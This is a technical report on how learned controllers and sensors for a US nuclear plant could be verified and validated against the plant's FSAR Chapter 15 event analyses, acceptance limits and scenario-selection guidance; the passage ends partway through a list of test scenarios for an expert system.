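# Verifying and validating learned controllers and sensors against the safety analysis of a nuclear plant

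## Safety analysis reports, plant control and learned controllers

Automatic controllers run much of a nuclear power plant, holding reactor power, coolant pressure and water levels near their intended values. Nearly all of them follow rules that an engineer wrote. A learned controller instead uses a mapping from measurements to commands that engineers fit to recorded data or that a training program finds by trial in a simulator. A learned sensor is a model fitted to data that uses other measurements to estimate a plant quantity or check an instrument. To use either, a plant owner would have to show that it acts correctly in normal operation and in the disturbances and accidents that the plant must withstand. In the United States, each plant's final safety analysis report (FSAR) already sets out those conditions.

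### What the FSAR contains

The licence applicant writes the FSAR, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews it. The federal rule in eCFR's *Contents of applications; technical information in final safety analysis report* requires the applicant to describe the facility, present its design bases (the functions and values that the designers had to meet) and operating limits, and analyse the safety of its structures, systems and components as a whole. eCFR's *Contents of applications for operating licenses; technical information* keeps this requirement in Part 53, a newer licensing route.

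NRC staff review the safety analysis report using the agency's handbook, the *Standard Review Plan* (2007). The handbook is not law, so an applicant may depart from it, but must identify each difference and show how the alternative still meets the regulations. The 2007 text is still the latest final version of the handbook's introduction to Chapter 15, according to the index in the NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*. The staff issued a draft replacement in July 2023.

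The most relevant part of the FSAR here is Chapter 15, in which the applicant analyzes what happens when something goes wrong. The NRC's *Design-Specific Review Standard for mPower iPWR Design* cites four sections of the federal rules that require this analysis. Each analysis begins with one initiating event, such as a pump failure. The applicant then computes the plant's response with a physics program and sets out the sequence on a time scale: when the instruments signal a shutdown, when the control rods enter the core, which valves open, what the operators do, and how the plant reaches a stable state.

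### The events in Chapter 15

The NRC classifies each event by how often it should happen. An anticipated operational occurrence is a disturbance expected at least once in the plant's life. A postulated accident is not expected in the plant's life, but the applicant analyses it because the plant must withstand it. For example, the NRC counts a coolant pump losing power as an anticipated operational occurrence and a pump's rotor seizing as a postulated accident. Flow through the core falls gradually as the unpowered pump coasts down, but drops almost at once if the rotor seizes.

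Engineers often call the milder events transients, which Lochbaum (2013), in *Accidents and Transients*, describes as unwanted but preferable to accidents. The regulations build on the same preference by setting acceptance limits that allow very little harm from frequent events and more from rare ones. Some plants' reports use a finer scale. Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document*, for example, divides plant conditions into four classes: normal operation (Condition I), faults of moderate frequency (Condition II), infrequent faults (Condition III) and "limiting faults" (Condition IV).

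The NRC also sorts events into seven groups by their effect on the plant, since events with similar effects threaten similar limits and analysts can compare them. Most of the examples below concern the pressurised water reactor, in which water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators. There the heat boils a second body of water, and the steam drives the turbine.

| Event group | Anticipated operational occurrence | Postulated accident |
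|---|---|---|
| Too much heat removal | Feedwater heating fails, so colder water reaches the steam generators | A main steam pipe breaks |
| Too little heat removal | The turbine trips (shuts down suddenly) | A main feedwater pipe breaks |
| Loss of coolant flow | A coolant pump loses power | A coolant pump's rotor seizes |
| Reactivity and power-distribution errors | A control rod withdraws by mistake | The reactor's pressure ejects a control rod |
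| Gain of coolant | Emergency cooling starts when nothing called for it | None in the NRC's list of examples |
| Loss of coolant | A relief valve opens by mistake | The largest coolant pipe breaks in two |
| Radioactive release from a subsystem or component | None in the NRC's list of examples | Workers drop a fuel assembly or a fuel cask |

Failure to shut down falls outside these groups. In this event, an ordinary disturbance occurs and the protection system signals a scram (the rapid insertion of the control rods), but the rods do not go in because a common fault has disabled the scram system. The NRC's draft *Standard Review Plan* (2023) classes this as a beyond-design-basis event, along with a station blackout. Analysts may use realistic inputs for such events, but must use deliberately pessimistic ones for the seven groups.

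The groups overlap. Loss of ordinary AC power belongs under "too little heat removal", but it also stops the coolant pumps, so the core loses flow while the plant is losing its means of removing heat. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* separates this event from a simple loss of electrical load, because a plant that has only lost its load still has power for its auxiliary equipment.

A single event can require more than one calculation. A turbine trip gives the highest coolant pressure under one set of starting conditions and the smallest margin against overheating the fuel under another. The NRC expects the applicant to find and analyse both sets.

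### Control and protection

A nuclear plant has separate automatic systems for control and protection. The control system keeps the plant at its intended operating point. The protection system shuts the reactor down or starts safety systems when a measurement reaches a limit. For example, the control system continuously adjusts the feedwater valve to hold the water level in a steam generator steady. If the level still falls to a fixed low limit, the protection system scrams the reactor and starts the auxiliary feedwater pumps.

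Applicants may take credit for the protection system in Chapter 15, meaning that their calculations may rely on it to limit the damage. They must list the setting and longest expected delay of each function they credit, and show that the function still works after the worst single failure. NRC reviewers check that applicants credit only safety-related equipment, though the reviewers may consider a technical case for using non-safety-related equipment as a backup.

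Ordinary controllers fall within the safety analysis. The NRC lists the failure of one control component as an anticipated operational occurrence, so a controller can start an event. A controller can also change the course of an event. When a malfunction adds water to the coolant system, whether reactor power rises depends partly on how the automatic controls respond, according to the NRC's *Standard Review Plan* for that group of events. The applicant therefore has to state to what extent each analysis assumes that the normal controls are working. The same would apply to a learned controller for feedwater or reactor power, even if no calculation took credit for it.

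### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether a system meets its written specification, and validation checks whether it does what the plant needs under realistic conditions. A system can pass one and fail the other, and the steam generator is again a good example.

Suppose a specification requires the controller to increase feedwater flow in proportion to how far the measured level falls below the setpoint. An engineer verifies the controller by feeding it a series of falling level signals and confirming that the valve command rises by the right amount each time. But in a real steam generator at low power, a rush of cold feedwater collapses some of the steam bubbles in the water, and the measured level drops further before it recovers. The controller then adds even more water, and some minutes later the level overshoots, perhaps far enough to trip the plant. The fault is in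 the specification, so only validation with a realistic model of the boiling water or with the plant itself would expose it.

This shrinking and swelling is also one reason why engineers look beyond simple control rules in the first place.

### How engineers make a learned controller

One method is imitation. Engineers start with an expert controller, which may be a skilled operator or an algorithm that is accurate but too slow to run in real time. They record many pairs (*x*, *u*), where *x* is the set of measurements at some moment (level, steam flow, feedwater flow, power) and *u* is the command that the expert gave. They then choose a flexible function *f* with adjustable numbers *θ*, usually a neural network, and have a computer adjust *θ* to make the average error as small as possible:

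average of ( *f*(*x*; *θ*) − *u* )² over all recorded pairs.

A controller trained on recordings of an expert copies the expert closely where the recordings are dense. But a good expert rarely lets the plant drift, so the recordings contain few examples of drift. A small copying error can push the plant into one of these rarely recorded states, where the next error is likely to be larger. Engineers can reduce the problem by running the controller in a simulator, recording what the expert would have done in each new state, and retraining on the enlarged data set.

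Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The engineers write a reward, a score for each time step. For the steam generator the reward might subtract the squared level error, a small charge for moving the valve, and a large penalty for a reactor trip. The training program then runs the controller in a simulator many thousands of times, tries variations on its commands, and shifts *θ* towards those that raised the expected total

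*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and *γ*, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The method can find a control rule better than any that the engineers had. It also requires a great many bad commands along the way, so nobody would do the early training on a power reactor. The finished controller therefore depends on the simulator, and where the simulator is wrong, training may have rewarded the wrong action. In reactor physics the method is still young: Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics*, describe it as a field awaiting further exploration.

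Research on learned sensors is more developed than research on learned controllers. A learned sensor is trained much like a controller that imitates an expert, except that it learns to predict a measured or simulated plant quantity instead of the expert's command. Feedwater flow is a natural target because deposits in the flow meter can make it read high, so that the plant's computer overstates reactor power and the operators run the plant below its licensed power. A model trained on data from a clean meter can estimate the true flow from pressures, temperatures and turbine output. Engineers can also check instruments by training a model to predict each reading from all the others and flagging any reading that stays too far from its prediction. Zhang and colleagues review examples of both uses, including models that track the distribution of power across the core and a neural network that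 detects anomalies in reactor signals. They also find that such models need to generalise better to conditions unlike their training data.

### Why there is no line-by-line specification

A conventional level controller may consist of one formula:

valve command = *K*ₚ × (level error) + *K*ᵢ × (level error added up over time).

A reviewer can trace each term in the formula to a requirement, find the line of code that carries it out, and test that line. A small neural network used in place of the formula might take in six measurements, pass them through two layers of 64 units each, and output one command. It would contain 4,673 adjustable numbers. The code that multiplies and adds them is short, and a reviewer can verify it in the usual way. But the numbers determine how the controller behaves, and training sets them together, without a written requirement for any of them.

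The training objective is written down, but it makes a poor specification because it scores average performance. If a pump seizes in one simulated run out of 10,000, a poor response in that run hardly changes the average. Training can therefore end with a high score and a controller that acts badly in an event that Chapter 15 analyzes individually.

Some learned models, such as small decision trees, are easier to read than a neural network because a reviewer can follow every branch and know what the model will do. But the tree's thresholds came from data, and no document states what the command should be at each branch. Similarly, a reviewer of a learned sensor has no physical equation to check, only a record of how well the sensor matched past readings.

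Engineers can still write requirements for the outcome, for example that the level must stay within stated bounds after a turbine trip, whatever commands the controller gives. The FSAR is the obvious place to look for such requirements.

### AI in US plants in late 2026

US nuclear plants now widely use AI for documents and defect reports, but not for plant control. In October 2026, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported that operators had been offered AI tools for nearly all of the 94 US reactors that year and had accepted them for most. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the article at length.

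One of the tools is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), a language model that answers staff questions with citations to source records and finds accounts of similar past problems in the industry. Its developer, Atomic Canyon (2026), opened it to the North American fleet in August after a six-month pilot. The company built it with three industry bodies and names Constellation Energy, which has 26 reactors, as a user. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes it as a way for plant staff to work through large numbers of documents. A rival, Nuclearn, claims more than 65 US partners for its own document tools.

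This kind of software is well suited to defect reports. Plants log every problem in a condition report, from a broken office chair to a leaking pipe, and experienced staff spend tens of hours sorting them, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* also describes a trial in which a government team used AI to turn a safety analysis document into a 208-page licence application in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks.

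Two reported uses are closer to the plant's equipment. Nuclearn (2026) launched a product in July that combines live sensor data with maintenance records to help engineers diagnose alarms, and says that several plants already use it. At the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania, AI identified miscalibrated sensors before they forced a power reduction, according to Verdantix's *Nuclear's Comeback Needs A Two-Way Power Exchange With AI*. An analyst firm's marketing blog is weak evidence, but if the account is right, Limerick is using something close to a learned sensor. Even these tools only inform staff, who decide what to do.

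*Spectrum* wrote that the NIVA and Nuclearn models "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". The remark covers only two suppliers, so it doesn't establish that the same is true across the fleet. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese account of the same article. Automatic control has advanced further on research reactors. Patel (2026) reported in September, in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, that engineers at Purdue University had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and in real time.

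## What the safety analysis requires of a controller

Chapter 15 contains limits on the plant, such as a maximum coolant pressure, but not the valve command that a controller should send at any moment. An engineer has to derive pass or fail conditions for a learned controller from those limits, by working out what behaviour keeps the plant within them.

### The acceptance limits

The NRC's *Introduction* (2007) to its guidance on Chapter 15 gives the limits that reviewers apply.

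| Quantity | Anticipated operational occurrence | Postulated accident |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure in the coolant and main steam systems | Below 110% of the design value | Below acceptable design limits, allowing for brittle as well as ductile failure |
| Heat-transfer margin of the fuel | Above the 95/95 limit (explained below) | Any rod below the limit counts as failed, and the offsite dose must stay within federal guidelines |
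| Temperature of the cladding (the metal tube around the fuel) | No separate limit in the general criteria | At most 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) in a loss-of-coolant accident |
| Escalation | Must not cause a postulated accident without another, independent fault | Must not disable the systems needed to cope with it |

A federal rule sets the cladding temperature limit, so the limit binds applicants in a way the handbook does not. For a loss of coolant, the same rule limits oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness and hydrogen to 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and cooling must continue for as long as the fuel gives off significant heat.

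The heat-transfer margin needs more explanation. Water cools a fuel rod well while small bubbles form on the cladding and break away. If the rod gives off too much heat, the bubbles merge into a blanket of vapour that insulates the rod, and the cladding heats up and may eventually fail. Engineers call this change departure from nucleate boiling, and they measure the margin against it with a ratio:

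DNBR = (heat flux at which the vapour blanket would form) ÷ (actual heat flux at that point).

DNBR needs a margin above 1 because engineers predict the change with formulas fitted to experiments, and they know the reactor's power, flow and temperature only approximately. The NRC's *Thermal and Hydraulic Design* (2007) therefore sets the criterion that the hottest rod should have at least a 95% probability, at a 95% confidence level, of avoiding the change. The confidence level allows for the chance that a limited set of experiments gave too favourable a result. The applicant uses this "95/95" criterion to calculate a limit somewhat above 1, and DNBR must stay above that limit throughout the event. The NRC also accepts a limit chosen so that at least 99.9% of the rods avoid the change.

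The limits differ between plants, so an engineer should take them from the plant's own FSAR. Plants licensed on the four-condition scale may accept damage to a small fraction of the fuel in an infrequent fault, but a new plant would have to treat the same faults as anticipated operational occurrences and keep the cladding intact. The NRC's draft *Introduction* (2023) would also replace the 110% figure with stress levels from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code and add limits on melting at the centre of the fuel and stretching of the cladding.

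### From a calculation to a pass or fail condition

Take a turbine trip, to which the limits for an anticipated operational occurrence apply. For the pressure calculation, the applicant starts the plant at an unfavourable point in its normal operating range, includes the worst single failure in the protection system, and computes the coolant pressure *P*(*t*) until the plant is stable. With *P*₀ as the design pressure, the plant passes if

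max over *t* of *P*(*t*) < 1.10 *P*₀.

Suppose the design pressure is 2,500 psi. The limit is then 2,750 psi, and a calculated peak of 2,690 psi passes with 60 psi to spare. For the fuel, the applicant chooses conditions that reduce the heat-transfer margin instead, and the plant passes if

min over *t* of DNBR(*t*) > the 95/95 limit.

Both results depend on assumptions about the controls. The applicant assumed that the plant was inside its normal range when the turbine tripped, that the ordinary controls then behaved in a particular way, and that no control failure could start a worse disturbance than those in Chapter 15. A new controller can make any of these assumptions false even if the FSAR does not change, so the controller must keep each one true.

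### Keeping the plant within the assumed starting conditions

The applicant specifies how far quantities such as core power, inlet temperature, pressure and flow may fluctuate, and how uncertain their values are. Reviewers check that each calculation starts from a suitable point within that operating band. If *l*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are the lower and upper ends of the band for quantity *x*ᵢ, after an allowance for instrument error, the controller must ensure that

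*l*ᵢ ≤ *x*ᵢ(*t*) ≤ *h*ᵢ for every *i* and every *t* in normal operation.

The NRC's *Control Systems* (2015), the draft of guidance that the NRC finalized in August 2016, describes the corresponding review. Reviewers confirm that the control systems can keep their variables within the prescribed ranges, and they examine how the plant responds to ordinary load changes and to upsets such as a turbine trip or a feedwater disturbance.

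The inequality must hold at every moment, but training usually rewards a good average. Suppose the applicant's loss-of-feedwater calculation starts with the steam generator level 5 percentage points below its setpoint. A learned controller might halve the average level error but still let the level fall 8 points below the setpoint during a few load changes a year. It would be better on most measures but would fail this duty, because a loss of feedwater at one of those moments would start with less water than the applicant assumed.

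Staying inside the band may not be enough either. The NRC draft lets applicants use either pessimistic starting conditions or realistic ones with a proper treatment of their uncertainty. An applicant who uses realistic conditions may take the starting levels from records of the old controller. If the learned controller reduces valve wear by letting the level sit near the bottom of the band, it satisfies the inequality, but the old records no longer describe the plant. The owner would then have to check the distribution of levels as well as their limits.

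### Not making an analysed event worse

Once an event begins, the ordinary controls keep acting unless something stops them. Under NRC guidance on control systems, reviewers confirm that the applicant has considered both what the control systems do during each event and what happens if they do nothing. They also confirm that safety does not depend on any control function.

In practice, applicants include control action in the analysis only where it would make the result worse. For example, the control system lowers coolant pressure by spraying cooler water into the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the coolant under pressure. When analysing a turbine trip, analysts typically assume that the spray does not work when they are looking for the highest coolant pressure, and that it does when they are looking for the smallest fuel margin, since the vapour blanket generally forms more easily at lower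 pressure.

The NRC's 2023 draft is the clearest on harmful action. An applicant must analyse non-safety equipment in whichever permitted operating condition gives the worst result, and may not assume that a running system fails in a way that ends the event. The draft's example is a control rod that withdraws by mistake while the feedwater controls keep working. If the applicant assumed that feedwater failed at the same moment, the falling steam generator level could trigger an early scram in the analysis and make the event look milder than it is.

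The exception for non-safety equipment used as a backup is narrow. For example, after a main steam pipe break, the NRC draft lets an applicant rely on certain components in the steam and feedwater systems if a safety component has failed, but not as the main means of meeting a limit. Any equipment the applicant credits also needs operating limits in the plant's technical specifications, the part of the licence that sets the conditions for running the plant. Under these terms, an owner would find it hard to justify credit for a learned controller's ability to handle accidents.

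The duty can be written as follows. Let *y* be any quantity that has a limit, with its sign chosen so that higher is worse, and let *Y*(*e*) be the worst value that the applicant reported for event *e*. For every Chapter 15 event and every permitted starting state *x*₀, the plant with the learned controller must satisfy

max over *t* of *y*(*t*; *e*, *x*₀) ≤ *Y*(*e*).

Keeping the plant's behavior within what the FSAR reports is a stricter requirement than staying below the acceptance limit. If the FSAR reports a pressure peak of 2,690 psi and the learned controller raises it to 2,720 psi, the plant still meets the 2,750 psi limit. But the FSAR no longer describes the plant's behavior, and the owner has to redo the analysis before claiming that the plant passes.

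For a conventional controller, analysts can often find the worst case by running the calculation once with the controller working and once with it idle. A learned controller might do something else, such as turning the spray on late or cycling it in step with the pressure. The result may then fall outside the range of the two calculated cases, so the owner needs evidence about the responses the learned controller can produce.

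### Keeping the worst failure within the analysis

A control failure counts as an anticipated operational occurrence, so its consequences have to fit within the analysis of those occurrences. The NRC asks reviewers to confirm that no failure of a control component, or of a supporting system such as its power supply, produces plant conditions more severe than that analysis describes. If *A* is the set of anticipated operational occurrences in Chapter 15, then for every such failure *f*

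max over *t* of *y*(*t*; *f*) ≤ max over *e* in *A* of *Y*(*e*).

The set *A* leaves out the postulated accidents, such as a broken steam pipe. The limits for that accident allow fuel damage and the limits for a control failure do not, so an owner could not defend a controller by showing that its worst failure is milder than a broken steam pipe.

The NRC includes software design errors among the failures to consider. A bad response that a controller learned in training probably counts as such an error, because nothing has broken and the code runs as its fitted parameters specify. An early edition of the NRC guidance explicitly required applicants to consider failures of "total systems" as well as components. This suits a learned controller because one network may produce every command.

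Reviewers do not normally consider several independent control failures at once, but this helps the owner only if the failures are independent. The NRC draft counts several failures caused by one occurrence as a single failure. Its definition concerns safety functions, but the same reasoning applies to a network that sends four wrong commands because of one unfamiliar input.

An accident may also cause the control failure. Steam from a broken pipe can disturb nearby instruments, and even accurate readings during an accident may be unlike anything in the training data. If the controller then sends a bad command, that command is a consequence of the accident. The NRC asks reviewers to check that such consequences do not make an event worse than Chapter 15 describes, so the applicant cannot dismiss the bad command as an unlikely second fault.

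A comparison with Chapter 15 is also only as reliable as the original analysis. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 96-41* (1996) describes feedwater disturbances that took temperatures and power beyond the range the plant had analyzed. The owner's analysis assumed that a bypass valve opened and some drain pumps tripped, cooling the feedwater by less than 35 °F and raising power by less than 10%. The plant computer's estimate of power also read 4% below the true value because the feedwater was unusually cold. A learned controller that used this estimate would have acted on the wrong power level during an event already more severe than the one analyzed.

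### A feedwater example

Suppose a plant has three steam generators, each with its own feedwater valve. The applicant analysed one valve failing fully open, which was reasonable because each valve had its own conventional controller. The owner then replaces the three controllers with one neural network that commands all the valves, so a single bad output could open all three at once.

Rough arithmetic gives an idea of the difference. Suppose a fully open valve passes 150% of its normal flow and the pumps can supply all three. Feedwater arrives at 227 °C and boils at 280 °C. Each extra kilogram takes about 260 kJ to reach boiling, while a normal kilogram takes about 1,800 kJ to heat up and turn into steam. Early in the event, before the pressure changes much,

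extra heat removal ÷ full power ≈ (extra flow ÷ normal total flow) × (260 ÷ 1,800).

One open valve increases total flow by a sixth and removes extra heat equal to about 2.4% of full power. Three open valves increase it by half and remove extra heat equal to about 7.2%. The steam generators then return colder water to the core. Colder water is denser and slows neutrons more effectively, so in most conditions reactor power rises and DNBR falls.

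The old analysis of one valve opening may not bound a failure that opens three, and only a new calculation can show whether it does. The owner cannot multiply the old result by three, because one open valve cools one part of the core more than the rest, which can concentrate power there, while three open valves cool the core more evenly. The one-valve event might still be worse for local fuel temperatures, even though the three-valve event removes more heat.

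Ordinary equipment has sent wrong commands to several components at once. An NRC table of plant events records that one failed electrical circuit at Surry 2 shut all three main feedwater valves, and the reactor scrammed when the steam generator levels fell. At Salem 2, a short circuit sent the feedwater pumps a false demand for maximum speed. The extra flow lowered the pressure at the pump inlets, so the pumps tripped and the plant lost feedwater. An operator then scrammed the reactor.

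The kind of failure seen at Surry is easier to cover because applicants already analyse a complete loss of normal feedwater. That analysis may well bound the consequences of a learned controller closing every valve, so the owner should look more closely at failures that open valves.

Some plants already have an analysis of this kind. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, for two proposed boiling water reactors in Texas, includes an event called "Feedwater Controller Failure–Maximum Demand", which starts with a failure of the controller instead of a valve. The NRC's *Item A-47* describes a wider review in which staff looked for control failures, "singly or in selected combinations", that could cause problems such as overpressure. For a learned controller, an engineer would have to choose the combinations based on which outputs the same network commands. A network that moved both the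 control rods and the feedwater valves could add reactivity and cold water at the same time, two disturbances that Chapter 15 normally treats as separate events.

#### Limiting the outputs

The owner can put a simple device between the network and the valves that refuses any command above a fixed limit. In this example, the device must keep the total extra flow no higher than in the one-valve analysis. If *W*ᵢ is the flow through valve *i* and *W*₀ its normal value, then

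(*W*₁ − *W*₀) + (*W*₂ − *W*₀) + (*W*₃ − *W*₀) ≤ 0.5 *W*₀.

Capping each valve separately at about 117% of normal flow would achieve this. Capping only the sum would give the controller more freedom, because one valve could open fully while the others stayed at normal flow. But a cap on the sum requires one device that reads all three commands, which adds another shared component that can fail. With either cap, the applicant still has to show that spreading the extra water over three steam generators is no worse than sending it all to one.

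The limiter should run on separate hardware from the network, because one fault in a shared processor could defeat both. With separate hardware, all three valves open only if the network sends a bad command and the limiter has also failed, and reviewers do not normally consider two independent control failures. But the limiter could fail and go unnoticed for months, so the owner needs to test it regularly.

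Limiting the outputs also reduces performance. During a fast load change, controlling the level may require more than 117% flow for a short time, and the limiter will block it. A tight limit can remove much of the benefit that led the owner to try a learned controller.

#### Analysing the new event

The alternative is to let the controller keep its full output range and add "all feedwater valves open" to Chapter 15. The applicant calculates the event under the same rules as the others and compares the result with the limits for an anticipated operational occurrence. If the result meets the limits, the new event bounds this failure. If it doesn't, the owner can change the protection system or go back to limiting the outputs. Adding an event also affects whether the owner may make the change without prior NRC approval.

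Fully open valves may not be the worst case. A large opening can quickly trigger a protective signal that shuts off feedwater, while a smaller one may hold the plant at raised power, just short of that signal, for much longer. The applicant therefore has to try a range of constant openings. It also has to try changing commands, because a controller could swing the valves back and forth in time with the natural rise and fall of the water level.

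Limiting the outputs is probably the better starting point for most owners. It needs less new analysis, and a simple device is easier to inspect than a large set of calculations. Either remedy, done properly, does not depend on the network's weights. The owner can assume the network sends the worst command it can and show that the plant still stays within its limits. The owner still needs separate evidence that the controller keeps the level in its band and responds well to a turbine trip.

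### The burden of proof for control and for protection

That kind of argument works in a control system because another system protects the plant. Federal design criteria require the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the reactivity control system, such as an accidental rod withdrawal, as the NRC's 2007 introduction notes. An owner who uses a learned controller to move the rods can therefore rely on the protection system to handle the controller's mistakes, provided that they stay within the malfunctions the applicant analysed and that the control and protection systems are independent.

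If the learned part performs the protection function, the owner loses this argument. Chapter 15 takes credit for the protective action, so the owner has to show that the action will happen. For every event *e* that needs it,

*t*action(*e*) − *t*limit(*e*) ≤ *τ*,

where *t*limit is the moment at which the plant reaches the condition for a shutdown, *t*action is the moment at which the protection system acts, and *τ* is the longest delay that the applicant used in the analysis. Suppose a learned function responds correctly in 999 of 1,000 simulated variants of an event. In a control system, the remaining variant may be a disturbance that Chapter 15 already covers. In a protection system, it is a case in which the reactor does not shut down when the applicant said it would.

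Redundancy helps much less with learned controllers than with ordinary equipment. Protection systems have several parallel channels so that one can fail without preventing a shutdown. But four channels that run the same trained network will all make the same mistake when they receive the same misleading inputs. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) gives reviewers guidance on failures in which a hidden design defect disables several digital channels together. One answer is diversity, meaning a different kind of equipment that can do the same job. For a learned trip function, the obvious choice would be a conventional trip. But if the conventional trip can protect the plant unaided, the owner needs another reason to install the learned one, such as fewer unnecessary shutdowns.

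The formal requirements for safety and control systems also differ. Safety systems in most plants must comply with a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, IEEE 603, or its predecessor. For control systems, reviewers may use IEEE 603 only as a starting point. The NRC still expects a structured development process for control software, similar to the one for safety software, but lets reviewers adjust it for the control software's lower safety significance. It also expects the design to limit false actuations and unnecessary demands on the safety systems, so a learned controller that trips the plant every month would be hard to defend even if each trip stayed well within the limits.

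An owner also has more to prove if it relies on a control system as a backup to the protection system. For example, it might credit the learned feedwater controller with keeping water flowing if a shared software defect disabled the protection system. The NRC directs reviewers to judge the parts credited as backup by the stricter criteria for diverse instrumentation and control systems. The owner would have to show that the controller works when needed, and could not do so by adding an output limiter.

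## Choosing the test scenarios

The requirements drawn from Chapter 15 apply to every event and every permitted starting state. That is more cases than anyone could simulate, so the owner has to choose which to run. The nuclear industry faced the same choice with expert systems, the AI of the 1980s and early 1990s. An expert system applies if-then rules that its developers wrote from specialists' knowledge.

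The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, worked on the problem early. Its *Verification and validation of expert systems for nuclear power plant applications* described the techniques for doing this as very new. In March 1995, *Guidelines for the Verification and Validation of Expert System Software* (NUREG/CR-6316, volume 6), by Mirsky, Hayes and Miller, gave EPRI and the NRC a procedure for choosing the tests.

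A validation scenario is a realistic test of the running system within its intended range of use, usually in a situation known to be difficult. Engineers run these scenarios last, on the complete system. By then, testers should have inspected the code and tried inputs outside the intended range.

### What the industry was doing in 1995

Mirsky and colleagues contacted 11 organisations and reviewed 29 documents, and obtained data on 39 software validations. They found no regulation, standard or guideline on how many scenarios to run or what kind. Testers had used from 2 to about 3,860 scenarios, mostly between 10 and 70. The highest number was for ANSYS, a general stress analysis program that its developers could check against thousands of textbook problems.

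Most of the programs in the survey calculated reactor physics or the plant's response to a disturbance, but one was a digital feedwater controller for a boiling water reactor. Its testers used about 22 textbook cases and about 37 comparisons with other software. The survey lists no plant data for it.

The survey documents what engineers did but gives little evidence that it worked. Mirsky and colleagues presumed that a set of scenarios was acceptable if the NRC had accepted the software, and they did not measure how many faults the scenarios found. Nearly all the programs also fell into the middle of three classes of verification and validation stringency. The NRC's *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, the summary volume of the same series, assigns these classes by a system's complexity and how much depends on its being correct. The 1995 team had less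 confidence in its advice for the most stringent class, which would presumably include a learned protection function.

### The six types of scenario

Mirsky and colleagues sorted the scenarios by where the expected result comes from.

| Type | Source of the expected result | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLANT | Measurements from an operating plant | Real equipment at full scale | Mostly normal operation; instruments drift and records have gaps |
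| TEST | Measurements from an experimental facility | Many calibrated instruments | Usually a scaled-down copy of a plant |
| BASICS | A textbook solution from first principles | The right answer is known | Usually too simple to represent a whole plant |
| CODE | Results from other accepted software | Can reach cases that nobody has measured | The other software may be wrong too |
| LICENSING | Cases that NRC rules or guidance call for | Covers the regulator's concerns | Deliberately pessimistic, so no measurements match it |
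| REGRESSION | Earlier results from any of the other types | Reveals unintended effects of a change | Of little use for entirely new software |

For new software, they rank the scenario types by how closely each represents the way a real plant behaves: PLANT, TEST, BASICS, CODE, LICENSING. For software with only minor changes, REGRESSION goes first and the rest keep their order. A learned controller that replaces a conventional one is new software, even if it has the same inputs and outputs. Retraining it later raises separate problems.

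Recorded plant events are harder to use for testing a controller than for testing a physics program. An engineer can give a physics program the starting conditions of a recorded event and compare its prediction with what happened. But a controller's commands change what happens next. Suppose the old controller opened a feedwater valve to 80% and the water level recovered in four minutes. If the learned controller opens the valve to only 60%, the record cannot show whether the level would have recovered.

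The engineer therefore has to recreate the event in a simulator, first running the old controller to check that the simulator reproduces the record, then running the learned one. The result is partly a PLANT scenario and partly a CODE scenario, so it deserves somewhat less trust than the top rank suggests. Records of serious events are also scarce.

### Why licensing scenarios come last but are compulsory

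LICENSING scenarios were the most common type in the survey. They made up 38% of the total in its summary chart, which must have left out the thousands of ANSYS problems. Ranking LICENSING scenarios last seems odd, especially since the procedure requires engineers to include every one that applies.

Engineers use the ranking to decide where to look first for evidence that the software matches a real plant. The inclusion rule requires someone to test the specific events that worry the regulator, however good the other evidence is.

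Licensing scenarios provide weak evidence that a simulation is realistic, because analysts assume high power, an unfavourable starting point and a failure in the safety equipment all at once. No plant has recorded such an event, so engineers can compare the simulation's result only with that of other accepted software given the same inputs, and the two may agree because they share an error.

LICENSING scenarios probably deserve a higher ranking for a learned controller than for a physics program. An engineer needs a second source to check a physics program's prediction, but can judge a controller's commands by whether the plant stays within the limits and results in the FSAR. A LICENSING scenario therefore gives a clear pass or fail for the controller but not for a physics program. The simulator that computes the pressure still needs its own validation.

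### The selection procedure

Mirsky and colleagues set out six steps.

1. List the scenario types that could apply to the software.
2. Decide whether the software is new or a minor modification.
3. Decide how many scenarios to run. New software needs more than modified software. For the most stringent class, there should be enough to explore anything that could lead to a hazard.
4. Fill the list from the highest-ranked type. Move down a rank when the good cases run out, do not suit the software, or leave part of its intended range uncovered. Add every LICENSING scenario that applies.
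5. Search regulations, plant documents and other organisations' tests for specific events, and choose the set that best covers the intended range.
6. If there are still too few, invent some. Choose a difficult situation, devise a trigger for it, work out the states that should follow, and decide what end state the system should reach.

The procedure determines the types of scenario and roughly how many to use, but an experienced nuclear engineer still has to choose the events. The paper states that no calculation can show that a set of scenarios is adequate.

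#### System A

The test procedure was tried on two expert systems. System A helps the operators of a boiling water reactor choose and follow emergency procedures, and the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan had installed a version of it. The test procedure called for at least 12 to 20 scenarios.

For PLANT scenarios the team wanted well-documented events, and the best documents came from the NRC's special inspection teams. These are rare: in 1991 the NRC received about 1,900 event reports and sent out 16 such teams. The search, which also took in other NRC and EPRI reports, produced six cases:

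- stability tests at Peach Bottom 2
- an excessive cooldown at LaSalle 1
- feedwater oscillations that tripped the reactor at Dresden 3
- a loss of offsite power at Vermont Yankee
- an unwanted interaction between two safety systems at River Bend 1
- a partial failure to scram at Browns Ferry 3.

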